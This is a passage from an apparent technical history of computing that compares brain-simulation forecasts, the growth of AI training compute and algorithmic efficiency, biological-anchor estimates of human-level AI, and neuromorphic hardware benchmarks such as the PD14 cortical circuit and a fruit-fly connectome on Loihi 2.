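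There is also little evidence that the model behaves like a brain. Feng and colleagues show the activity of 5,638 neurons from four voxels, in a normal state and in a version meant to represent epilepsy. In the epileptic version, the excitatory neurons fire in more irregular clusters. The team presents this as a step towards studying brain disorders, but doesn't compare the pattern with recordings from patients. They also acknowledge a mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and fMRI signals. The Digital Brain had about half as many synapses but was better tested against human data.

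### Diesmann's forecast

After the 2013 run on K, Diesmann predicted that exascale computers, which perform 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would be able to simulate the whole human brain "at the level of the individual nerve cell and its synapses". He based this on the ability of a machine like K to represent 1% of the brain's network. He hoped to see exascale computers within a decade.

He was right about the date, because Frontier passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in June 2022. He also seems to have been right about the number of neurons. The Digital Brain simulated 86 billion neurons on a cluster that Wang and Aimone estimate was about a tenth as fast as an exascale machine.

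Synapses are the harder part of the forecast. Diesmann's 1% evidently refers to them, since 10.4 trillion is about 1% of 1,000 trillion. If the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses, CerebroSim has simulated a tenth of that number and the Digital Brain about a twentieth. Wang and Aimone put the Digital Brain's share at roughly a tenth and conclude that the largest current machines are about powerful enough to model every synapse.

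Their conclusion, like Diesmann's forecast, is about FLOP/s. An exascale machine is about 100 times as fast as K, which matches the 100-fold increase in network size. But the 1% network used about a petabyte of memory, so the whole brain would need about 100 petabytes at the same storage per synapse. Frontier has about 9 petabytes, El Capitan 5.4 and LineShine 13. Even at only 24 bytes each, 1,000 trillion synapses that can learn would need 24 petabytes.

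For synapses that can't learn, the forecast is probably correct. If CerebroSim's full run stored its synapses, a network ten times as large would need about 46,000 LineShine nodes, twice as many as the machine has. Based on the 144-node test, regenerating the synapses instead would take about a third of the memory and reduce the requirement to roughly 15,000 nodes. The simulation might be very slow, but Diesmann did not predict that it would be fast, and his own took 40 minutes to simulate one second.

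In a more recent forecast, which RIKEN includes in its 2026 presentation, Igarashi expects whole-brain simulation of a mouse in 2030 and of a non-human primate in 2040. A human brain would then need about ten times more computing power. These dates are later than those of simulations with 86 billion neurons because Igarashi has in mind models that researchers could check against a real brain. He based the dates on trends in both supercomputers and brain measurement, and faster computers alone won't bring them forward because researchers still have to measure the brains.

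## 2010 to 2026: AI training outgrows the supercomputer trend

In September 2012, an image-recognition program called AlexNet won a major contest by a wide margin. Three researchers at the University of Toronto had trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the training took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Titan, which became the fastest machine on the TOP500 that November, could have done that many operations in 27 seconds.

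Training Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly a billion times as much. El Capitan would need nine years for that at its TOP500 speed, though much less time with the lower-precision numbers that AI developers use. The top speed on the TOP500 rose only about a hundredfold between the two models. Training compute could grow faster because AI developers started far below what existing supercomputers could do, then used many more chips for much longer.

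### Matrix multiplication keeps chips busy

GPUs can do the same operation on many numbers at once, which game developers wanted for drawing pixels. The same ability suits neural networks, because nearly all of their arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which combines every row of one grid of numbers with every column of another.

Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, but the two matrices and the result contain only 3n² numbers. With n = 4,096 and two bytes per number, that is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations on 100 megabytes of data, or about 1,400 FLOP per byte. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, while its memory supplies about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, so the chip needs about 300 FLOP per byte to stay fully occupied. A large matrix multiplication provides several times that. By contrast, a synaptic event in a spiking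 simulation may require only one addition for every 12 bytes of data.

Training involves such large matrices because developers process many examples together. The chip fetches a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens. Training programs commonly reach a third to a half of a chip's peak speed, while the largest brain simulations reach one or two per cent.

Neural networks also tolerate rounding errors, so developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then sometimes 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold increase over ten years in the amount of training a given power supply can support to lower precision, and a twelvefold increase to more efficient hardware. Training totals count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so some of the growth in FLOP comes from switching to easier, less precise operations.

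### Estimates of the growth rate

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published an influential analysis, *AI and Compute*. They looked at 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017.

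Sevilla and colleagues discussed both results in 2022 and collected a much larger sample of 121 systems. They found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months after about 2010, with a plausible range of four to nine months.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov's comparison implies about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. With that figure, training compute doubled every 3.2 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, close to Amodei and Hernandez's result. But Epoch AI's table lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less, which gives a doubling time of 5.8 months.

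AlphaGo Zero learned from millions of games against itself, and generating those games took most of the computing. The lower figure probably excludes that computing. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master out of a 2024 analysis because including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

Sevilla and colleagues also drew a separate trend for very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, in which training compute doubled every 9.9 months. They based it on 16 models that they first picked out by intuition, and they weren't confident that the distinction was real. When they looked only at record-setting models, training compute grew about as fast after 2015 as before.

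According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a growth rate of fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months.

| Model | Year | What it did | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | Recognised objects in photographs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading Go player | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
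| GPT-3 | 2020 | Wrote fluent text | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 2022 | Solved many school-level word problems | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Passed many professional exams | Over 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Roughly matched GPT-4, with public weights | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | Reasoned at length before answering | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

The recent figures are less certain because companies stopped publishing training details. Epoch AI searched for models with undisclosed training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP by looking for benchmark scores at least as good as those of GPT-4 or other models known to exceed that level. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a developer with much better methods could get the same scores with less compute.

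### More chips, longer runs and more money

Training compute depends on the number of chips, how long they run, how fast each one is and how much of that speed the program uses (its utilisation). Epoch AI fitted a trend to each factor for the largest models since 2018:

- The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, which accounts for about 40% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.
- Running time grew 1.53-fold a year, or about a third.
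- The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, or about a quarter.
- Utilisation grew about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had data, so the percentages leave it out.

Multiplying the first three rates gives 3.6-fold a year, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute, because some models lack data on some factors. If the number of chips and the running time had stayed fixed, training compute would have grown only 1.41-fold a year. At that rate it doubles every two years, which matches Moore's law and is about the pace of AI training before 2010.

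Individual projects show the increase in chips. Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google used 800 GPUs for a 2016 network and Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. At 40% of peak speed, Meta's chips would sustain 6.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and take about ten weeks to perform the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP needed to train the model.

Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose the release date is fixed, algorithms improve threefold a year and the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, for a combined rate of 4.05. The useful work from a run of L years is then proportional to

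L × 4.05⁻ᴸ

This is greatest when L = 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months, which matches the limit from Epoch AI's model. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest runs will reach that limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, the best length falls below six months. Developers would then need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

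Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth a year, almost exactly the growth in training compute. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this also covers serving customers and running experiments.

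The money went into large data centres, few of which appear on the TOP500. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. Its successor, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much capacity as about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

Extending the fivefold trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run by December 2026. Colossus 2 could perform almost exactly that much computation in three months, so the hardware for such a run existed, but no developer had disclosed a run that large.

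The supply of chips may also become a constraint. Sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as training compute. At these rates, the biggest model would need a larger share of the world's AI chips each year, even allowing for longer training runs. That share can still grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the total in 2025.

### Strong models with less compute

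In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had been well below this trend. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some of these had advanced the state of the art. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

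*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who had tried to estimate the compute of Claude models, observed that "most" leaves room for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would still be less than the compute used for Grok 4, released the year before.

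Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he thinks a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss capable models, and that Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' training compute, the recent part of the growth curve is too steep.

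Kaplan also published data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 to 149. The gains from reinforcement learning also took computing power, but they wouldn't show on a chart of pretraining compute.

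Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress in the models' measured capabilities has sped up much less, and researchers disagree about why.

### How fast do methods improve?

Before Anthropic's disclosure, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had tried to separate better methods from more compute. Any single benchmark is too easy for some models and too hard for others, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula for a model's score is

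score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply scores change with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Here C is a position on their scale, not training compute.

They then needed to know how much capability extra compute buys when the methods stay the same. Meta's Llama models came in families of different sizes with the same training recipe, so the team could compare models within each family. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for every unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Among the most capable models, better methods added 0.297 a year on top of that. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of

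e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

each year. The range is enormous, from 1 to 50, mainly because the Llama families disagree about the value of extra compute. If the team instead followed the models with the most efficient methods at each date, the estimate was about ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

By their central figures, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year, and better methods add about 0.30. The total, 0.57, is close to the best models' actual improvement of 0.55 a year. Compute and methods thus contributed about equally through 2025, which is a weaker claim than Kaplan's. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of overall progress to algorithms.

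Anthropic's methods seem to have improved faster than the sixfold rate or started ahead. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could match Grok 4 with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By then, Claude models trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP had far surpassed Grok 4, which would be hard to do with less than two and a half times the compute needed to match it. Anthropic's methods may already have been better than xAI's in 2025. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he can't see their data.

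Another is that methods have begun to improve faster because AI systems help with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these estimates.

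A small experiment gives a much lower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or less than twofold a year, whereas a sixfold yearly gain would have totaled about 47,000-fold.

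The two studies measure different things. Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning, and their models were tiny by 2025 standards. They also argue that better model design helped mainly by making large runs possible, because it kept training stable and within memory limits. This makes it hard to say how much progress came from hardware, because 100,000 chips may be nearly useless without a method that would save almost no computation on ten.

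### The brain as a yardstick

These growth rates don't show how much compute is enough for human-level AI. Moravec had used the retina to estimate this, and in 2020 two researchers at Open Philanthropy took up the question again. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software.

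Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate based on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per event to cover processing in the synapse and the receiving neuron, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Physics also limits how much computation the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, enough to erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can do the equivalent of at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument conclusive, but he put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough.

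An Nvidia V100 cost around $10,000 in 2020 and did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten would have reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Yet no AI could do what a person does. Training was the obvious thing missing. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that took a billion times as much computing to train as it needs to label one picture.

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates to forecast when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her 2020 draft report considered several biological anchors, or comparisons that suggest how much training compute might be needed. The largest counted all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The smallest counted what one brain does while a person grows up:

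10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years. With Carlsmith's full range for the brain, this lifetime anchor runs from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

Language models passed 10²² FLOP in 2019. The date for 10²⁴ is less clear. Epoch AI's table lists Google's FLAN at 2 × 10²⁴ in September 2021 but LaMDA, which Google built from the same pretrained model, at 3.6 × 10²³, so at least one of those figures is probably wrong. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used about 10²⁴ that December. PaLM, in April 2022, is the first model clearly above 10²⁴, since its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens give 2.5 × 10²⁴ by the usual formula. By 2025, Grok 4 had passed the top of the range.

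PaLM could explain jokes and solve many arithmetic problems, but it was far from matching an educated adult. ChatGPT appeared seven months later and GPT-4 within a year. By the end of 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. So passing the anchor roughly coincided with the start of very useful AI, though this may be luck, since the range was four orders of magnitude wide.

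One reason PaLM fell short is that it learned much less from each word than people do. Someone who hears 30,000 words a day hears about 330 million by the age of 30, and PaLM was trained on over 2,000 times as many tokens. Evolution had also prepared human brains to learn, which the lifetime anchor doesn't account for. Cotra gave this anchor about 5% of the weight in her forecast. Her overall median was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

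Cotra's forecast also depended on how quickly methods would improve. She assumed that the compute needed to train transformative AI would halve every two to three years, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate implies a halving every four and a half months. Over the six years from 2020 to 2026, the two rates lead to compute requirements that differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. That is about the ratio between the highest and lowest of Carlsmith's plausible figures for the brain.

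## Neuromorphic machines, 1989 to 2026

Long waits for data slow brain simulations. Since the 1980s some engineers have tried to avoid these waits by building neuromorphic chips, whose circuits or layout imitate networks of spiking neurons. Carver Mead, a chip designer at Caltech, started the field and published the textbook *Analog VLSI and Neural Systems* in 1989.

### Analogue circuits and digital cores

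Mead built analogue neurons from transistors run at very low voltages, where the current through them rises exponentially with the control voltage. The current through a nerve cell's ion channels depends on voltage in a similar way, so a handful of transistors and a capacitor can act as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The circuit's voltage follows the neuron's voltage equation, so no processor has to solve it. Mead and his student Misha Mahowald used this method to build an artificial retina in which each pixel responded to the difference between its own brightness and the average around it.

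An analogue neuron can also run much faster than a biological one. Its voltage decays with a time constant

τ = C/g

where C is the capacitance and g the conductance of the leak. In a cortical neuron τ is around 10 milliseconds. BrainScaleS, an analogue system at Heidelberg University, runs up to 10,000 times faster than real time, according to EBRAINS's *Neuromorphic Computing*, which shortens a 10-millisecond time constant to one microsecond. A simulated day then takes about nine seconds. This is useful for studying slow processes such as learning.

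The drawback is that the neuron model is built into the hardware, so users can adjust it but can't replace it with a very different one. Engineers also have to calibrate the circuits to correct for small manufacturing differences, and every neuron takes up its own piece of silicon. Heidelberg University's *BrainScaleS-2* gives 512 neurons and 131,000 synapses for one second-generation chip. A system that links 24 of these chips will have 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses when fully equipped, according to EBRAINS's *Scaling up BrainScaleS-2*.

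Digital neuromorphic chips calculate each neuron's voltage in steps, like a program on an ordinary computer, but their layout is different. They have many small cores, each with the data for its own neurons and synapses in memory beside it, and spikes travel between cores as short messages. A core works on a synapse only when a spike arrives at that synapse. SpiNNaker, from the University of Manchester, uses the kind of low-power ARM processor found in phones, so researchers can program almost any neuron model. IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi have circuits designed for neurons.

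Both designs save energy when few neurons are firing. In a typical cortical model, the average neuron fires about three times a second, or once in roughly 3,100 steps of 0.1 milliseconds. An event-driven chip does no work on that neuron's synapses in the other steps. Digital circuits use much of their energy when they switch, so an idle core uses less. An analogue synapse mostly passes current only after a spike. The saving is incomplete because most digital chips still update every neuron at every step, and transistors leak some current when idle.

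### What the machines could hold

IBM's first neuromorphic chip, in August 2011, had 256 neurons. TrueNorth had a million three years later, and a system for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had 16 million in March 2016. Modha (2016), in *Mighty oaks from little acorns grow*, calculated the growth as 65,536-fold in under six years. Most of it came from replicating cores and chips, since TrueNorth contains 4,096 cores with 256 neurons each and the Livermore system contains 16 TrueNorth chips. IBM had already simulated much larger versions of the design with Compass.

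TrueNorth used only about 0.07 watts, but it reached a million neurons by limiting each one to 256 inputs. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, call this limit unrealistic. Neurogrid, an analogue machine that Stanford researchers described in the same year as TrueNorth, also had a million neurons. It ran in real time on about three watts and saved space by letting neighbouring neurons share synapse circuits.

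The SpiNNaker machine in Manchester has had over a million cores since 2018, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. Its successor at TU Dresden started up in April 2025 with 35,000 chips and more than five times the neuron capacity, according to the university's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025). It can simulate 5 billion neurons in real time. The original plan was for 10 billion, according to eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*.

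These capacities follow a rule of 1,000 neurons per core. neural-loop's *SpiNNaker 2*, a hardware guide, lists 152,000 neurons, 152 million synapses and a power draw of 2 to 5 watts for a chip with about 150 cores. The same rule gives the 175 million neurons of a 1,152-chip machine that Sandia, a US national laboratory, received in 2025. Peddie (2026) reports in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* that the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany got a larger machine, JUBIS, with 656,640 cores, in November 2026. At 1,000 neurons per core, it could hold about 660 million neurons.

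Intel's neuromorphic systems grew in a similar way. The first Loihi chip had about 128,000 neurons, and in 2020 Intel combined more than 750 of them in Pohoiki Springs, which had 100 million neurons and used under 500 watts. Loihi 2 has up to a million neurons per chip. Sandia National Laboratories' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* describes Hala Point, a 2024 system that has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven.

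| System | Year | Design | Neuron capacity | Synapse capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogrid | 2014 | Analogue | 1 million | Billions, using shared circuits | 3 W |
| TrueNorth, one chip | 2014 | Digital | 1 million | 256 million | 0.07 W |
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | 2018 | Digital | About 1 billion | About 1 trillion | Nearly 60 kW |
| Hala Point | 2024 | Digital | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | At most 2.6 kW |
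| SpiNNaker 2, Dresden | 2025 | Digital | 5 billion | About 5 trillion | 70 to 175 kW |
| Darwin Monkey | 2025 | Digital | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2 kW |
| JUBIS | 2026 | Digital | About 660 million | About 660 billion | 9 to 22 kW |

The power figures for the SpiNNaker machines are extrapolated from a 12-board test for the first generation and from the power of a single chip for the second. They exclude some equipment, such as the water cooling in Dresden.

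Darwin Monkey, from Zhejiang University in China, has 960 chips and can "mimic the workings of a macaque monkey's brain", according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025). Live Science's *China’s Darwin Monkey is the world’s largest brain-inspired supercomputer* ranks it as the largest, but the Dresden team made the same claim that year for SpiNNaker 2, which has more than twice as many neurons. A macaque has about 6 billion neurons, while Darwin Monkey has at least 2 billion.

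Synapse counts are a better basis for comparison than neuron counts. Darwin Monkey has room for about 50 synapses per neuron and Hala Point for about 110, while cortical neurons have thousands. With 3,900 synapses per neuron, as in a realistic cortical circuit, Hala Point could hold 33 million neurons, Darwin Monkey about 26 million, and the Dresden machine 1.4 billion. IBM's rat-scale simulation on Blue Gene in 2007 had 440 billion synapses, more than three times Hala Point's capacity, but it needed far more power.

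Even a single small device can run many neurons. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) lists a 2018 system that ran between 20 million and 2.6 billion neurons in real time on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. It did so by repeating patterns of connections instead of storing every connection.

The biological networks run on large neuromorphic systems have usually been much smaller than the capacities in the table. Wang and colleagues say that early platforms produced few large simulations, partly because detailed wiring diagrams didn't exist and partly because realistic networks didn't fit the hardware. Some systems also weren't built for neuroscience. eeNews Europe's *Intel breaks a billion neurons for world’s largest neuromorphic computing system* reports that Hala Point isn't intended for modelling brains, although it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human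 brain. The clearest evidence of what these machines can do comes from two much smaller networks, a patch of cortex and a fruit fly's brain.

### The same cortical circuit on every machine

The PD14 network, by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann, has about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, with excitatory and inhibitory neurons in each of four cortical layers. A smaller model could not give each neuron its natural number of inputs, and compensating for the missing ones can change the network's activity. Models of larger areas have more synapses but are less densely connected. PD14 is therefore a demanding test of whether a machine can simulate realistic wiring.

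When researchers use different networks, a faster result may just mean that the network was easier. With PD14 the work is always the same, about 9.6 billion synaptic events for ten seconds of activity. Senk and colleagues compare the machines by real-time factor and by energy per synaptic event:

energy per event = energy used during the run / number of synaptic events

The energy measurement should include everything that draws power from the wall socket, such as fans and network switches. A result counts only if the simulation is accurate enough, since researchers could otherwise save time by calculating less carefully. Spikes in such an irregular network won't match one by one, so the test compares statistics: how often neurons fire, how irregular the gaps between spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons are correlated.

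| Year | Hardware | Chip technology (nm) | Real-time factor | Energy per event (microjoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 Intel server processors | 22 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | 6 Intel server processors | 22 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 130 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 2018 | Nvidia V100 GPU | 12 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 130 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti GPU | 12 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
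| 2021 | Nvidia Titan RTX GPU | 12 | 0.70 | Not measured |
| 2022 | 4 AMD server processors | 7 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | 2 AMD server processors | 7 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU, NEST software | 5 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 2023 | Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU, GeNN software | 5 | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 28 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

SpiNNaker improved the most in a single year, with the same type of chip. Its designers meant it to run in real time with 1-millisecond steps, but PD14 needs 0.1-millisecond steps to be accurate. The first attempt ran 20 times slower than real time. For the second, programmers doubled the number of boards, spread spike processing over more cores, and changed the starting voltages, which had made too many neurons fire at once. The machine then finished every 0.1-millisecond step on time for 12 hours.

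Those 12 boards have 10,368 cores, so the machine ran fewer than eight neurons per core. The capacity of the full SpiNNaker machine is based on about 1,000 neurons per core. Some of the difference comes from the shorter time step, and some from PD14's neurons having more synapses than the designers planned for.

SpiNNaker was also less efficient than a GPU in this comparison. The V100 had used less energy per event a year earlier, although its figure is partly an estimate. SpiNNaker was at a disadvantage because it uses older, 130-nanometre technology, while the V100 uses 12-nanometre. If speed rises in proportion to the number of transistors that fit on a chip, the newer technology should be about 117 times faster, or (130/12)². SpiNNaker nevertheless ran PD14 faster than the V100, which suggests that its design is much better suited to the task. Its older technology roughly cancelled out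 that advantage, and researchers have seldom had the money to use the most advanced factories.

SpiNNaker 2 may have only a small energy advantage over GPUs. Senk and colleagues expect it to be about ten times as energy-efficient as the first generation, which would bring it to 0.06 microjoules per event. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, already used only 0.074 microjoules in 2023. But the PD14 network fits on one card, so the card never has to exchange spikes with others. A network a thousand times larger would be a better test of SpiNNaker's communication system.

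The FPGA cluster neuroAIx had the best results for both speed and energy. Its designers built dedicated fast circuits for neuron updates, fetched synapse data before it was needed, and added long-distance links so that spikes passed through fewer chips. By the figures in the table, it drew around 920 watts at twenty times real time, compared with about 260 watts for the RTX 4090 gaming card with GeNN. It was five times as fast as the card but only one and a half times as energy-efficient.

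The tests still differ in that some groups gave the neurons a steady background input and others a random one, which takes more work to generate. A machine can also pass the accuracy test without storing each synapse separately. Replacing all the synaptic strengths in a population with their average leaves the measured correlations unchanged, and the IBM system regenerated connections when it needed them. A network that learns would lose what it had learned if it used either shortcut. The comparison also excludes the time to set up the network, which can be substantial.

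Senk and colleagues hope to reach 100 times real time. Each 0.1-millisecond step of the simulation would then have to finish in one microsecond, but sending a message over a fast computer network takes between 0.5 and 5 microseconds. On GPUs, starting each operation also takes time. The GeNN program starts four operations per step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start, so it can't run PD14 at more than about ten times real time, however fast the arithmetic is.

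BrainScaleS already runs far faster than that, but only with a reduced model. One first-generation wafer, a disc of silicon with 384 connected chips, has 196,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses, a seventh of the number PD14 requires. Researchers also have to combine several neuron circuits to give one neuron enough inputs. The reduced model ran 10,000 times faster than real time and used at most 0.012 microjoules per event. A real brain uses 19 to 760 femtojoules per event (a femtojoule is a billionth of a microjoule), so this upper limit is 16,000 to 630,000 times higher.

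Claims about newer chips are hard to judge without a common test. *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* (Chik, 2026) describes a Peking University chip that stores data and calculates in the same memory array. The comparison was with the A100, a GPU from 2020, and the 478-fold figure probably comes from the task that suited the new chip best.

### A fruit fly's brain on twelve chips

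PD14's wiring follows statistical rules, which makes it more regular than a real brain's. Wang and colleagues at Sandia instead used the connectome of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left 15 million connections, and ran the network on 12 Loihi 2 chips. They describe it as the first nontrivial, biologically realistic connectome on neuromorphic hardware. Earlier neuromorphic models of the worm *C. elegans* had not included all 302 of its neurons, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026).

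The difficulty was uneven wiring. Most of the fly's neurons have a modest number of inputs, but one has 10,356, and each Loihi 2 core has only 128 kilobytes for synapse data. At first Wang and colleagues had to limit neurons to 4,096 inputs and use 20 chips. They then found a way to fit every connection onto 12:

1. They rounded the connection strengths to whole numbers between −256 and 255. Only 0.007% of the connections were outside that range.
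2. All the connections in the model have the same delay, so two inputs of equal strength have exactly the same effect on the receiving neuron.
3. Such inputs can share one entry in the core's memory. This reduced the largest number of entries for any neuron from 10,356 to 165.

The method required more messages, because a neuron now had to send separate spikes to targets that could previously have shared one. Loihi 2 sends short messages efficiently but has little memory, so saving memory was worth the extra messages. The method would fail in a network that learns, where each connection's strength has to change separately.

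As a test, the team stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar. The firing rates mostly agreed with those from Brian 2, a standard simulator for ordinary computers. Wang and colleagues traced the remaining differences to the limited strengths and to a simpler way of delivering the stimulus. They then made the whole network fire at various rates and measured the time needed to simulate one second:

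| Activity | Brian 2 (seconds) | Loihi 2 (seconds) | Loihi 2's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar test, about 0.1 Hz on average | 4.4 | 0.054 | 82-fold |
| 0.5 Hz | 10.1 | 0.19 | 54-fold |
| 5 Hz | 10.7 | 0.95 | 11-fold |
| 40 Hz | 14.0 | 5.8 | 2.4-fold |

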